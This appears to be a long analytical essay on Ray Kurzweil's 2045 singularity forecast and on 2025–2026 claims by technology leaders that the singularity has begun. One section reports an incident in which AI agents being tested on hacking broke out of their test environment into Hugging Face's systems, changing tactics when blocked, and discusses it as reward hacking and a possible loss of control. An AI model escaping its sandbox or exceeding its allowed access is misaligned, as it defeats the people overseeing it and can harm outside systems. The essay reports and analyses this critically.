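A larger gap is that Kurzweil uses the number of calculations as a measure of intelligence, though a billion times as many calculations need not produce a billion times as much intelligence. Elsewhere in the book he says that computing power is "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software matters even more, but he leaves software out of his calculation.

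### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's price forecasts depend on his law of accelerating returns, which requires new technologies to take over as older ones level off. Computing has moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expects three-dimensional molecular computing to come next. He also argues that as computers become more useful, people invest more in improving them, so the doubling time itself gets shorter.

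Kurzweil compares the trend to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the temperature and pressure of the whole gas. Likewise, he thinks, nobody can predict which company or chip will succeed, but the industry's overall progress is predictable. The comparison explains why a trend can be smooth even though each project is uncertain. It gives no reason to expect the same trend forty years later, because physicists know the laws that govern molecules, and there are no comparable laws for investment or invention.

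The date depends heavily on the doubling time getting shorter. On the book's website, Kurzweil says that information technologies double in power about every year, which makes them a billion times as powerful in thirty years. But in the calculation, the power that $1,000 buys grows by the same factor between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. If that means 2031 to 2045, the power has to double about every five and a half months. With yearly doubling from 2031, the billionfold increase would take until 2061.

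Kurzweil makes the acceleration explicit in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, where he expects technologies to be a million times more powerful within 20 years and a billion times more powerful within 25. A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, or one a year, and reaching a billion takes about ten more in the next five years, or two a year.

The book's figures also fit together poorly. Its chart of computer prices shows $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. The passage that dates the singularity has $1,000 buying only ten times as much in the early 2030s, and then a billion times more than that by the mid-2040s. Such slow growth followed by such fast growth is odd for a smooth curve. A few pages earlier, Kurzweil says that $1,000 will buy more power than all human brains "by 2050". This is compatible with the mid-2040s, but if he had used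 2050 in the calculation, his date for the singularity would have been 2050 too.

Kurzweil also applies the law to technology as a whole, where he thinks the rate of progress doubles more slowly, every ten years. He says that all the progress of the twentieth century would have taken about twenty years at the rate of 2000, and that the same amount again would take fourteen years, and then seven. In *Appendix L*, Bess objects that this quickly becomes absurd if taken literally.

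If each period is half as long as the one before, the periods last 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28 years in total, and progress becomes infinite in 2028. Under Kurzweil's rule, however, the rate doubles smoothly every ten years, so successive equal blocks of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These periods shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so progress never becomes infinite. Bess's objection therefore applies to the example but not to the rule, though it is still fair to doubt that the rate will keep doubling.

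### Why a billion?

Kurzweil predicts that new computers will match all human brains combined in the early 2030s. He thinks they would have an advantage, because machines share knowledge easily and always run at full capacity. But he does not call this the singularity, because it "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". He chooses 2045 because he expects new computers to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains by then, which he does consider profound.

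AI Impacts asks why the events of the early 2030s would not already be profound and disruptive. A billion might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened, but this would only give a latest date. *Halfway to the Singularity* (Letters from Prometheus, 2025) likewise notes that Kurzweil never explains why he prefers a billion to a million or a trillion.

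The date depends heavily on the level chosen. The table keeps 2045 as the date for a billion and shows when the curve would pass other levels. The last column assumes steady growth from equality in 2031 to a billion in 2045.

| New computers compared with all human brains | If power doubles every year | At the pace in Kurzweil's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2015 | 2031 |
| A thousand times | 2025 | 2036 |
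| A million times | 2035 | 2040 |
| A billion times | 2045 | 2045 |
| A trillion times | 2055 | 2050 |

With yearly doubling, replacing a billion with a million moves the date by ten years. At Kurzweil's faster pace it moves by about five.

Kurzweil discusses a similar source of error. He says that if the brain needs a thousand times more computing power than he estimated, the singularity will come only about eight years later. An error by a factor of a million would delay it by fifteen years, and a factor of a billion by twenty-one. He presents this as evidence that the forecast is robust. It is robust as a claim about "the next several decades", but this is much weaker support for a single year. Multiplying the threshold by a thousand would also delay the singularity by about eight years, and better neuroscience cannot correct the threshold, because it is not an estimate.

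In the same chapter, Kurzweil also describes the singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions". On the website he says it will begin when progress is too fast for people without enhanced intelligence to follow, and then says this will happen in 2045, citing the factor of a billion. He gives no argument that people would fall behind in the same year that computers reached that level. People could fall behind long before then, or could keep up by using computers to explain what other computers had done.

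### What will multiply?

Kurzweil has kept the year 2045 but changed his description of what will happen then. In 2005, he compared the intelligence of the machines that would be built in 2045 with all human intelligence at the time he wrote. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying instead that by 2045 people will have raised their "effective intelligence" a billionfold by merging with the machines.

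These two claims are consistent only if all the new machines count as part of us. Then a billion times the power of all human brains could also be called a billionfold increase in human intelligence. But computers might reach that total while few people had merged with them, or a few people might be greatly enhanced while the total was much lower.

*The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, gives a smaller figure for the expansion of intelligence. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes him as writing that "we will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045". Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) also quotes "millions-fold", and reports that he now expects the singularity sometime in the 2040s.

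Kurzweil may not have meant to lower the figure, since "many millions" is vague and could include a billion, which is a thousand million. If he meant something like ten million, though, the new figure is a hundred times smaller, a difference of between six and seven years of growth at one doubling a year. Slower growth would postpone the date if the threshold stayed the same. Kurzweil kept the date, so he either lowered the threshold or stopped using one.

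According to Letters from Prometheus, the sequel still emphasises falling computer prices but makes no quantified predictions about them. It describes the merger more concretely, with people connecting their brains to AI through an interface with between a few million and a few tens of millions of channels. Engineers could check whether such a device existed, but the 2005 calculation does not show when one will exist, because it includes nothing about surgery, brain implants or how many people would want one.

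### Computer prices since 2005

Data from the time of Kurzweil's forecast gave it some support. Letters from Prometheus cites a 2011 study by Hilbert and López, who estimated that the world's computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. The doubling time had therefore fallen from about sixteen months to twelve. If this acceleration had continued, capacity would have reached about 10³⁵ calculations per second in the mid-2040s, as Kurzweil predicted.

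Computing power per dollar did not keep growing at that pace. Letters from Prometheus calculates that $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2023. In Kurzweil's own data, the last entry, a Google AI chip from that year, falls short by a factor of about a hundred. Even this comparison favors Kurzweil, because Google's chip is designed for a single purpose, and he expected such chips, together with the use of idle computers, to reach 10¹⁶ by about 2020.

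Growth over the longer record has not been fast enough either. The New Republic reports that the computing power a given sum buys has grown by a factor of 20 quadrillion in 80 years, which is about 54 doublings, or one every eighteen months. At that pace, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys would rise from 10¹⁴ in 2023 to 10²⁶ in about 2082.

Letters from Prometheus estimates that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2045, and 10¹⁹ at most. With spending of a trillion dollars a year, as in Kurzweil's calculation, the likelier figures would give new machines only 1 to 10 per cent of the power of all human brains. The highest would give them a hundred times the power of all human brains, still ten million times less than Kurzweil predicted. Higher spending could make up part of the difference, but a tenfold increase is equivalent to only three or four doublings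 of computing power per dollar.

So the calculation no longer gives 2045 if we update only the prices, and anyone defending that date needs a different argument. Powerful AI could still arrive by then, because better software can achieve more with the same computers, and 10¹⁶ may be the wrong estimate of a brain's computing power.

The broader claim that technology as a whole is accelerating has found little support in economic data. If it were true, productivity should grow faster over time, since productivity reflects all kinds of innovation in proportion to their economic importance. Letters from Prometheus finds the opposite in the United States, where productivity rose by 112 per cent from 1950 to 1984 and by 73 per cent from 1985 to 2019. Growth also slowed within the later period, from 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004 to 18 per cent between 2005 and 2019. These figures stop before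 the recent spread of AI, so they are evidence against the claim that technology had been accelerating all along, but provide little evidence about the next twenty years.

Kurzweil wrote that by 2040 economic growth would make worries about American debt and the cost of Social Security look trivial. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* points out that more than half of the time from 2005 to 2040 has passed and asks whether any of this feels true. The question is reasonable for a forecast of steady acceleration, although most of the growth on an exponential curve comes near the end.

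### Does an exponential curve have a knee?

Kurzweil often defends the timing of his forecast by pointing to the shape of the curve. In a talk transcribed on the page *Ray Kurzweil*, he says "we're at the knee of the curve", the point where a graph seems to turn from almost flat to almost vertical. In his 2024 book, he writes that we are finally getting to the steep part.

An exponential curve has no fixed knee, or point where it turns sharply upward. If something doubles every year, a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 years. So if the knee is defined as the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the graph's height, it is always about 3.3 years before the right-hand edge, wherever the graph ends.

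| Last year on the graph | Position of the knee | Height of the curve in 2005, as a share of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Late 2001 | 100% |
| 2015 | Late 2011 | 0.1% |
| 2025 | Late 2021 | 0.0001% |

The curve is the same in all three rows. In the first graph, 2005 is at the top of a steep climb, and in the second it is in the flat part. The range of the vertical axis also affects where the knee appears. Cutting off the top half of the first graph moves the knee one year earlier. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the curve is a straight line and has no knee.

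Philip Winston made this point with a series of graphs that extend the same curve ten years at a time. The writer Kevin Kelly reproduces them in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, and concludes that the singularity is near at every moment on an exponential curve, so the idea is meaningless.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agrees that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but replies that its effects do not. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million computers to 80 million, also in three doublings, and transformed society.

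This is a good answer to Kelly's claim that the singularity is meaningless. Water warming at a steady rate also boils at a particular time. But we know when it will boil because physicists have measured the boiling point, which they did not get from a graph of the temperature. Kurzweil needs similar evidence that society changes when machines have a billion times the power of human brains. Without it, the internet example shows only that some level might matter.

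Kurzweil also agrees with Kelly that the singularity "is not a discrete event". His book likewise defines it as a future period of very rapid change that transforms human life irreversibly. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* considers this definition vaguer than the earlier one, the arrival of machine superintelligence. If the singularity is a period, 2045 can at most be a representative year within it or the year Kurzweil thinks it will start.

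The physicist Theodore Modis argues instead that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever, and that a better model is the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens out. On his account, a quantity at the apparent knee will grow only about another hundredfold, or about seven more doublings, which is far short of a billionfold. Unlike an exponential, a logistic curve has a scale of its own, because it has a ceiling. But early in its growth it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so a forecaster cannot tell from the curve alone how close the ceiling is.

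Kurzweil accepts that limits exist but thinks they are much too distant to matter. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that one kilogram of matter could in theory perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This shows that the laws of physics allow computers powerful enough for the forecast, but not that engineers can build them by 2045. A particular technology, or the money available for it, may reach its limit much sooner.

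### The chart that always points to the present

Kurzweil also offers a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, as evidence that change is accelerating. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time that passed before the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps getting shorter towards the present.

Kurzweil's chart stops about thirty years before the book appeared. The journalist Kevin Drum, writing in the Washington Monthly, extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart. This follows from the chart's pattern, in which the gap between major inventions is very roughly a third of the time since they occurred. The gap was several thousand years ten thousand years ago and a few decades a century ago. A month ago it would be about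 ten days, and it approaches zero as the time since an invention does.

Kelly argues that the chart would have shown a singularity at the present whenever someone drew it. The horizontal axis measures time before the present, so its zero is always now. If Benjamin Franklin had made the same chart in 1800, Kelly says, it would have shown a singularity in 1800.

He is right about the axis, but the conclusion holds only if Franklin had used a different list of milestones from Kurzweil's, with many recent inventions that people in 2005 no longer thought important. Suppose Franklin used the same milestones as Kurzweil, and the gap after each one was a third of the time from that milestone until 2005. An event just before 1800 would be followed by a gap of nearly seventy years, so Franklin's line would flatten out as it approached his own time and would not point to 1800.

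He might well have done so, because people remember recent events in more detail and have not yet forgotten the unimportant ones. It therefore matters who chose the milestones and when.

Kurzweil expected readers to suspect that he had chosen events to fit the line, so he combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", and found the same trend. Modis grouped the entries into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones, and these also followed the trend. This is good evidence that the pattern does not come from Kurzweil's taste, but weaker evidence that it is real, because modern authors all look back from about the same date and may share a bias towards recent events. Lists compiled in 1800 or 1900 would be a better test.

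In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He says a forecaster may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and must also show that new technologies can sustain the trend. According to him, the milestone charts are meant only to show that there has been acceleration. This is a fair defence of the charts, but it means they don't support 2045 in particular.

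### Paul Allen and the complexity brake

Kurzweil and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disagree about how fast researchers will learn to write the necessary software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argues that human-level AI requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to copy brains, or an equivalent system built from scratch. He thinks each of these is unlikely by 2045. He argues that science advances irregularly, and that each level of understanding reveals a more complicated one beneath it, which he calls the complexity brake.

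Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially too. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year when he wrote the book, and researchers were quickly turning the scans into working models. He also argues that the brain's design is much simpler than the finished brain, because the design has to fit into the genome, which he estimates contains only 30 to 100 million bytes after compression. The cerebellum, for example, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

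The neuroscientist David Linden answers that Kurzweil confuses collecting data with insight. Data may grow exponentially while understanding grows only linearly, as happened after genome sequencing became cheap. The genome argument has a similar weakness, because a short description can be very hard to decipher, and a small set of instructions for growing a brain does not reveal how the brain thinks.

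AI Impacts finds that Allen gives too little evidence to settle the matter, since "slow" progress towards a "distant" goal could still reach it by 2045. Deciding who is right would require comparable measures of progress in neuroscience and AI. Recent AI has mostly followed the third of Allen's routes. The New Republic traces programs such as ChatGPT to ideas about neural networks from the 1950s and 1960s, and developers built them without the detailed understanding of the brain that Kurzweil had planned to use. That counts against both Allen's doubts about building a system from scratch and Kurzweil's main explanation of where the software would come from.

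## If the singularity had already begun, how would anyone know?

Kurzweil's date is still nearly two decades away, but several technology company leaders said in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity had already begun. If they are right, people can look for the date in the historical record instead of forecasting it. But they would need to know which event to look for, and these leaders seem to have had different events in mind.

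### What the technology leaders said

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He claimed that people were close to building superintelligence, not that it already existed. Researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that this was different from a system rewriting its own code unaided. He expected the change to feel manageable, because "the singularity happens bit by bit".

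The rest of the essay fits badly with its opening metaphor. A traveller crosses an event horizon at a definite point, but Altman describes progress as "one smooth curve". An event horizon also hides what lies beyond it, yet Altman goes on to predict systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. He may have meant that nobody could stop the process any more. His closest argument for this is that the least likely part of the work is finished, which would make superintelligence probable but not unstoppable.

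Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on X in January 2026 that the world had entered the singularity, according to Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*. He repeated the claim on 22 July in response to a post about recent advances in AI, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. The post covered an incident earlier that month in which AI agents running on OpenAI models, while being tested on their hacking skills, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later, Musk explained that AI "is already superhuman at many things", as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

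Two other executives were more careful. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived. But Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He evidently thinks AGI can arrive without a singularity. In May Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the progress of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, as a dress rehearsal. Foothills come before the mountain, so his remark is better read as a forecast than as a claim that the singularity has begun.

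Altman spoke again on the Relentless podcast on 25 July, according to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, adding, "This is the moment." It is hard to see how a gradual process could have such a moment. Shivam observes that Altman was making a claim about a word and had no new capability to announce.

The most formal declaration came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In a lecture on 17 October 2026 at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok, he said, "I believe that this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun," the news site Asianet Newsable reports. His evidence was AI's progress on difficult problems in mathematics, physics, biology and other sciences. He expects discoveries made with AI to improve technology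 and infrastructure, which would then support better AI.

Even reports of this one lecture use "singularity" in different senses. Asianet Newsable presents Clark's singularity as an acceleration of science. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), the news agency Report's summary of a Reuters story, describes it as AI development outpacing human control. Either could happen without the other.

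### Why Stripe chose 1 January

The payments company Stripe went further than the others and named a day. Its position became firmer over about six months. In a February 2026 interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity*, its chief executive, Patrick Collison, said there was "at least a reasonable chance" that people would look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the first quarter of the singularity. Gizmodo's *What If This Was How You Found Out The Singularity Has Begun?* omits the hedge and quotes him as saying that he thinks they will. The hedged version is probably right, since almost the same words occur in the opening video of Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote*.

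At that event, on 29 April, Collison welcomed the audience to "day 119 of the singularity", which makes 1 January day one. He said Stripe was being a bit tongue in cheek, "but only a bit". By August, Stripe (2026) had told its investors in a letter that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity", and that it had operated on that basis since. Stripe conceded that the term is fuzzy. It also presented private ownership as an advantage in such times, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took as a sign that the company would not go public soon.

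Stripe's main evidence is that people are starting more companies. At the April event, Collison showed a chart of the number of new businesses launching on Stripe each month since 2019, which turned sharply upwards at the beginning of 2026. AI might well affect this number, because software agents can now write much of the code that a new online business needs. But the chart covers only Stripe's customers, so the number would also rise if Stripe won business from its competitors, or if founders began charging customers sooner after starting.

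The same chart also jumped in 2020, when new businesses surged at the start of the pandemic. Collison pointed out that the number never returned to its earlier level. A sudden and lasting rise in firm creation can therefore happen without any new kind of intelligence, so the second jump needs some further feature to make it the start of a singularity. In the February interview, Collison also placed a "phase transition" in 2025, when new customers became more numerous and did better on average, which would support an earlier date.

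Monthly figures cannot identify a specific day, so Stripe presumably chose 1 January because it starts the year. The date is exact but arbitrary, like dating the start of the Industrial Revolution by a patent. A company may find such a date useful for planning, but that gives outsiders no reason to adopt it.

*The silicon god delusion*, from the finance newsletter ftav, complains that Stripe's letter discusses the singularity only in terms of company formation, and asks whether the event is global or confined to Stripe's main market in North America. It adds that AI's effects on productivity and employment are barely visible so far. Stripe could answer that new companies come first and productivity gains later, but it would then have to wait for the productivity figures before it could say whether the January inflection was the start of the singularity.

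Two investors who had joined Meta discussed the date with Collison the next day, in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. Friedman agreed that it felt like the singularity, but called this "the slow part", because people in the laboratories still make the decisions, hold meetings and sleep. He expects the steep part to start when AI systems take over that work. Gross said another reason to pick the first quarter of 2026 was that fears about safety had started to slow large companies' adoption of AI. He also admitted that "we don't really know what a singularity is". The three men could agree on a rough date because they didn't first have to settle what had happened then.

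### Marcus's checks

In July 2026, Marcus wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he could tell, none of the executives had defined the term. He therefore tried several common definitions and concluded that the world had not met any of them.

- If the singularity is a merger of people with AI through brain implants, it has plainly not happened.
- If it is technological growth beyond human control, people can still switch the systems off. Marcus notes that a person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that the company's usual safeguards were not in place.
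- If it is the point past which nobody can foresee the future, Marcus doubts that the world has reached it, though he gives little argument of his own.
- If it is Good's machine, which far surpasses every person at everything, current AI falls well short. Eighteen months earlier, in a bet with the researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus had listed ten tasks for AI to do as well as the best people or better. By his count it could do two at most.

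He also observed that the promised age of abundance had not come, and that companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again. This rehiring is weak evidence, because a company can misjudge what AI will do for its business no matter how advanced the technology is.

The ten tasks are a better test, since Marcus fixed them before he knew how AI would develop. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* lists some of them, including screenplays good enough for an Oscar, legal briefs without invented cases and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. But Marcus is a party to the bet and did the counting himself. Judges could also disagree for years about which discoveries deserve a Nobel Prize.

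A larger problem is that Marcus mostly checks whether the singularity has arrived, while Clark and Stripe say that it has begun. Historians who think the Industrial Revolution had begun by 1780 do not expect to find railways then. Similarly, a lack of superhuman screenwriters does not show that an intelligence explosion has not started.

Anyone who uses this defence must explain what distinguishes the beginning from what came before. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have improved their tools with other tools since the "flint and iron age". Programmers have long done the same with compilers, which translate code into instructions for a machine. The singularity began in prehistory if any feedback from technology to technology counts, but by every account, including Friedman's, it has not begun if the test is research without people. A date in 2026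 needs a threshold between the two, and nobody who declared the singularity named one.

The declarations can still be tested, as long as each is tested in the sense that its speaker seems to have intended.

| Speaker | Apparent sense | Evidence that would bear on it | What that evidence shows in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Gradual change in which AI helps to build better AI | How much faster AI research goes with AI's help | Large gains on some tasks, while people still set the goals and check the results |
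| Musk | Machines that surpass people at many things | Comparison with the best people across most kinds of work | Better than people at some tasks and poor at others |
| Hassabis | A steep rise that lies ahead | None needed for a start date, since he gives none | Not applicable |
| Friedman | The slow phase before AI improves itself | How much of the research still waits for people | People remain in the loop |
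| Stripe | A break in long-run economic trends | Firm creation and productivity in the whole economy | A steep rise among Stripe's customers, but little sign in productivity or employment |
| Clark | Faster progress in science as a whole, AI included | The overall rate of discovery, with and without AI | Impressive single results, but no agreed measure of the rate |

Musk's sense is the easiest to satisfy and the least informative. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and Deep Blue was superhuman at chess in 1997. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, object to the whole comparison, saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". If they are right, there is no single point at which machines overtook people, though one could still date when machines became better at a specified list of jobs.

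### Did the Hugging Face attack show a loss of control?

Most of the July commentary focused on the attack. According to Shivam, Hugging Face's own investigation found that the attackers took about 17,600 separate actions over several days and changed tactics whenever something blocked them. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, told Business Insider that AI had "slipped from our control". Of the commentators Shivam lists, only Barrat agreed with Altman.

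Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping a test environment would be one part of the singularity. The other would be an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The agents were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, classed the behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

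Jackson's distinction is useful, but goals and control are separate matters. A system could cause harm that nobody can stop while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. Marcus's point about the missing safeguards shows that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, but not that anyone was in control while it was going on. Still, losing control for several days is different from losing it permanently, which the definition seems to require. Later incidents might show how long people need to regain control, and whether that time is getting longer.

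### Crossing the event horizon unnoticed

People might not notice the singularity when it begins. In comments to Business Insider reported by The Week, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared it to falling into a black hole. Someone who falls in will "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, while everything seems the same as before.

The physics is right, at least for a large black hole, and it shows that a boundary can be both sharp and imperceptible. But physicists can say where the horizon lies because they define it as the boundary of the region from which light never escapes. Even they can't always locate it exactly from present observations, since matter that falls in later makes the hole larger and moves the horizon outwards. A point of no return in AI would also depend on later events. Whether people in 2026 could still have changed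 course depends partly on what they could have done in 2030, so nobody could establish it in 2026.

Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems cannot keep learning from experience. He did not say that the crossing had happened. He compared using one of these systems to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This comparison is more helpful than the black hole, because researchers can look for the missing ability.

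Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met. According to Shivam, Russell pointed out that a month earlier Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the singularity means that machines do the research, Altman's own schedule puts it at least a year and a half after his declaration. Altman could reply that he meant the start of a gradual process, but he had already said that in 2025.

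The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He argued that an exponential curve seems to turn upwards wherever one stands on it, so the feeling of being at a critical point is no evidence of being at one. Altman makes the same observation about curves in *The Gentle Singularity* to explain why the singularity will feel smooth to those who live through it.

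Hindsight helps only if people have a criterion to apply. Economists in the United States announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. They had a working definition of a recession and a year of figures on jobs, incomes and output. Nobody has agreed on the corresponding figures for a singularity, so another year of data would not resolve whether Marcus or Clark was right.

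### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most promising place to look is inside the companies that build AI, because recursive self-improvement would start there. Axios defines full recursive self-improvement as AI repeatedly helping to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. "Minimal" has no sharp boundary, so Shivam oversimplifies in calling this a threshold that people can in principle check because "Either a system is doing this, or it isn't." By Axios's definition, the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement in August 2026, because people still chose research goals, validated results and oversaw the computers.

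Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports on its own models. Shivam lists three of its figures.

| What Anthropic measured | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the code merged into its production software | More than 80% | The rest |
| Average speed-up achieved on a test of training code | About 52 times | About 4 times for a skilled person |
| Share of the available improvement achieved on a problem in AI safety research | 97% | 23%, for two researchers working about a week |

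None of these shows how much faster research as a whole has become. Suppose a researcher spends 40 per cent of the working week writing code, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The coding then takes 4 per cent of the old week and everything else still takes 60, so the researcher finishes in 64 per cent of the time. Research is about 1.6 times as fast, even though AI does nearly all the coding. Even if coding took no time, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

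The second figure measures how much faster the AI made a piece of code run, so it is little evidence about ideas unrelated to code speed. The safety experiment comes closer to real research, since the AI agents worked on an open-ended problem from start to finish. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and those tasks are much of the difficulty in research. Anthropic itself concluded that its models still lagged well behind in choosing their own goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

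METR's time horizon is measured outside the companies. Shivam reports that it rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is about seven and a half doublings in a little under two years, or one every three months on average. This is very fast, but two measurements are not enough to tell whether the doubling time was getting shorter. If it stayed constant, the growth was exponential and gives no reason to pick one date in those two years over another as the beginning of the singularity.

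The intervals between new models got shorter. According to figures from Forbes that Shivam cites, Claude Opus 4 appeared 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's next leading model came 186 days later, and another followed 73 days after that. Each later interval was about 40 per cent as long as the one before. This resembles Solomonoff's series, in which ever shorter generations add up to a finite time. If the pattern had continued, the next interval would have lasted about a month, and infinitely many new models would have appeared within about seven weeks. Instead, the average interval in 2026 was about 60 days.

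So the intervals no longer shrank at anything like the earlier rate, as Ord would expect if training and testing a model take some minimum time. Even this reading is uncertain, because a release is partly a marketing decision. A company may divide one large improvement among three releases, or work on several models at once. The generation times that Ord wants companies to report would be better evidence than release dates.

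Clark's examples of discoveries do not show that improvements in AI are bringing further improvements sooner, as an explosion requires. If AI doubled a laboratory's research speed once and never increased it again, the laboratory could produce the same list. Even an observer who saw every improvement would need a long series of them to tell acceleration from luck.

### What would the economy show?

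Clark also described a scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American output reaches about $44 trillion in 2030. Asianet Newsable compares this with a current level of $30.77 trillion and calls it a rise of nearly 50 per cent, though the two figures give 43 per cent. Neither Asianet Newsable nor Report says whether the $44 trillion includes inflation, which makes a considerable difference to the yearly growth rate.

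| Length of the period | Yearly growth if $44 trillion excludes inflation | Yearly growth after inflation if $44 trillion includes 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Four years, from 2026 | 9.4% | 7.2% |
| Five years, if $30.77 trillion is the total for 2025 | 7.4% | 5.3% |

Any of these rates would be extraordinary for a rich country in peacetime, and Clark conceded that the number "sounds very outlandish". The scenario assumes that AI keeps getting better, so it illustrates what could follow and is not evidence that a singularity has begun. Its growth rates are also far below the 30 per cent a year that forecasters often require for explosive growth. The American economy grew faster than in this scenario during the Second World War because of government spending on the war, so if output did reach $44 trillion, economists would still have to find out why.

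They would therefore look at more than total output. The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, if computers and software can replace other inputs, especially labour, easily enough, productivity growth should accelerate and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital instead of to workers. Nordhaus examined such trends in American data and concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate the AI systems that Altman and Clark have in mind, so the result cannot refute them, but anyone can repeat the tests as new figures come out.

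Economic tests would be slow to detect a singularity, however. Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, since companies must redesign how they work, governments must develop expertise, and workers must decide when to trust systems that keep changing. Factories were also slow to benefit from electricity. Many owners first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old layout. They gained much more once they rebuilt the factory around small motors, decades after the first power stations opened. Productivity figures from 2026 would probably look ordinary whether or not Stripe was right about 1 January.

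## What would it mean for humans and machines to be indistinguishable?

A singularity might not show up in productivity figures for decades. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil also predicted that there will be "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine". This could mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| What becomes indistinguishable | What an observer would have to find |
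|---|---|
| Conversation | Judges who exchange messages with people and machines cannot tell which is which |
| Bodies and brains | Most people have devices in their brains that carry information both ways and help them think |
| Thinking | Most of a typical person's thinking happens outside the biological brain |
| Legal or moral standing | Machines have the same rights and duties as people, or most people believe they should |

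Any of these could happen without the others. A chatbot can pass for a person in a world without brain implants, and a parliament could give rights to machines that nobody would mistake for people. Kurzweil mostly has a merger in mind, and Nautilus quotes him saying that "the AIs will become part of us". But the only test with written rules that he has agreed to is a test of conversation.

### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

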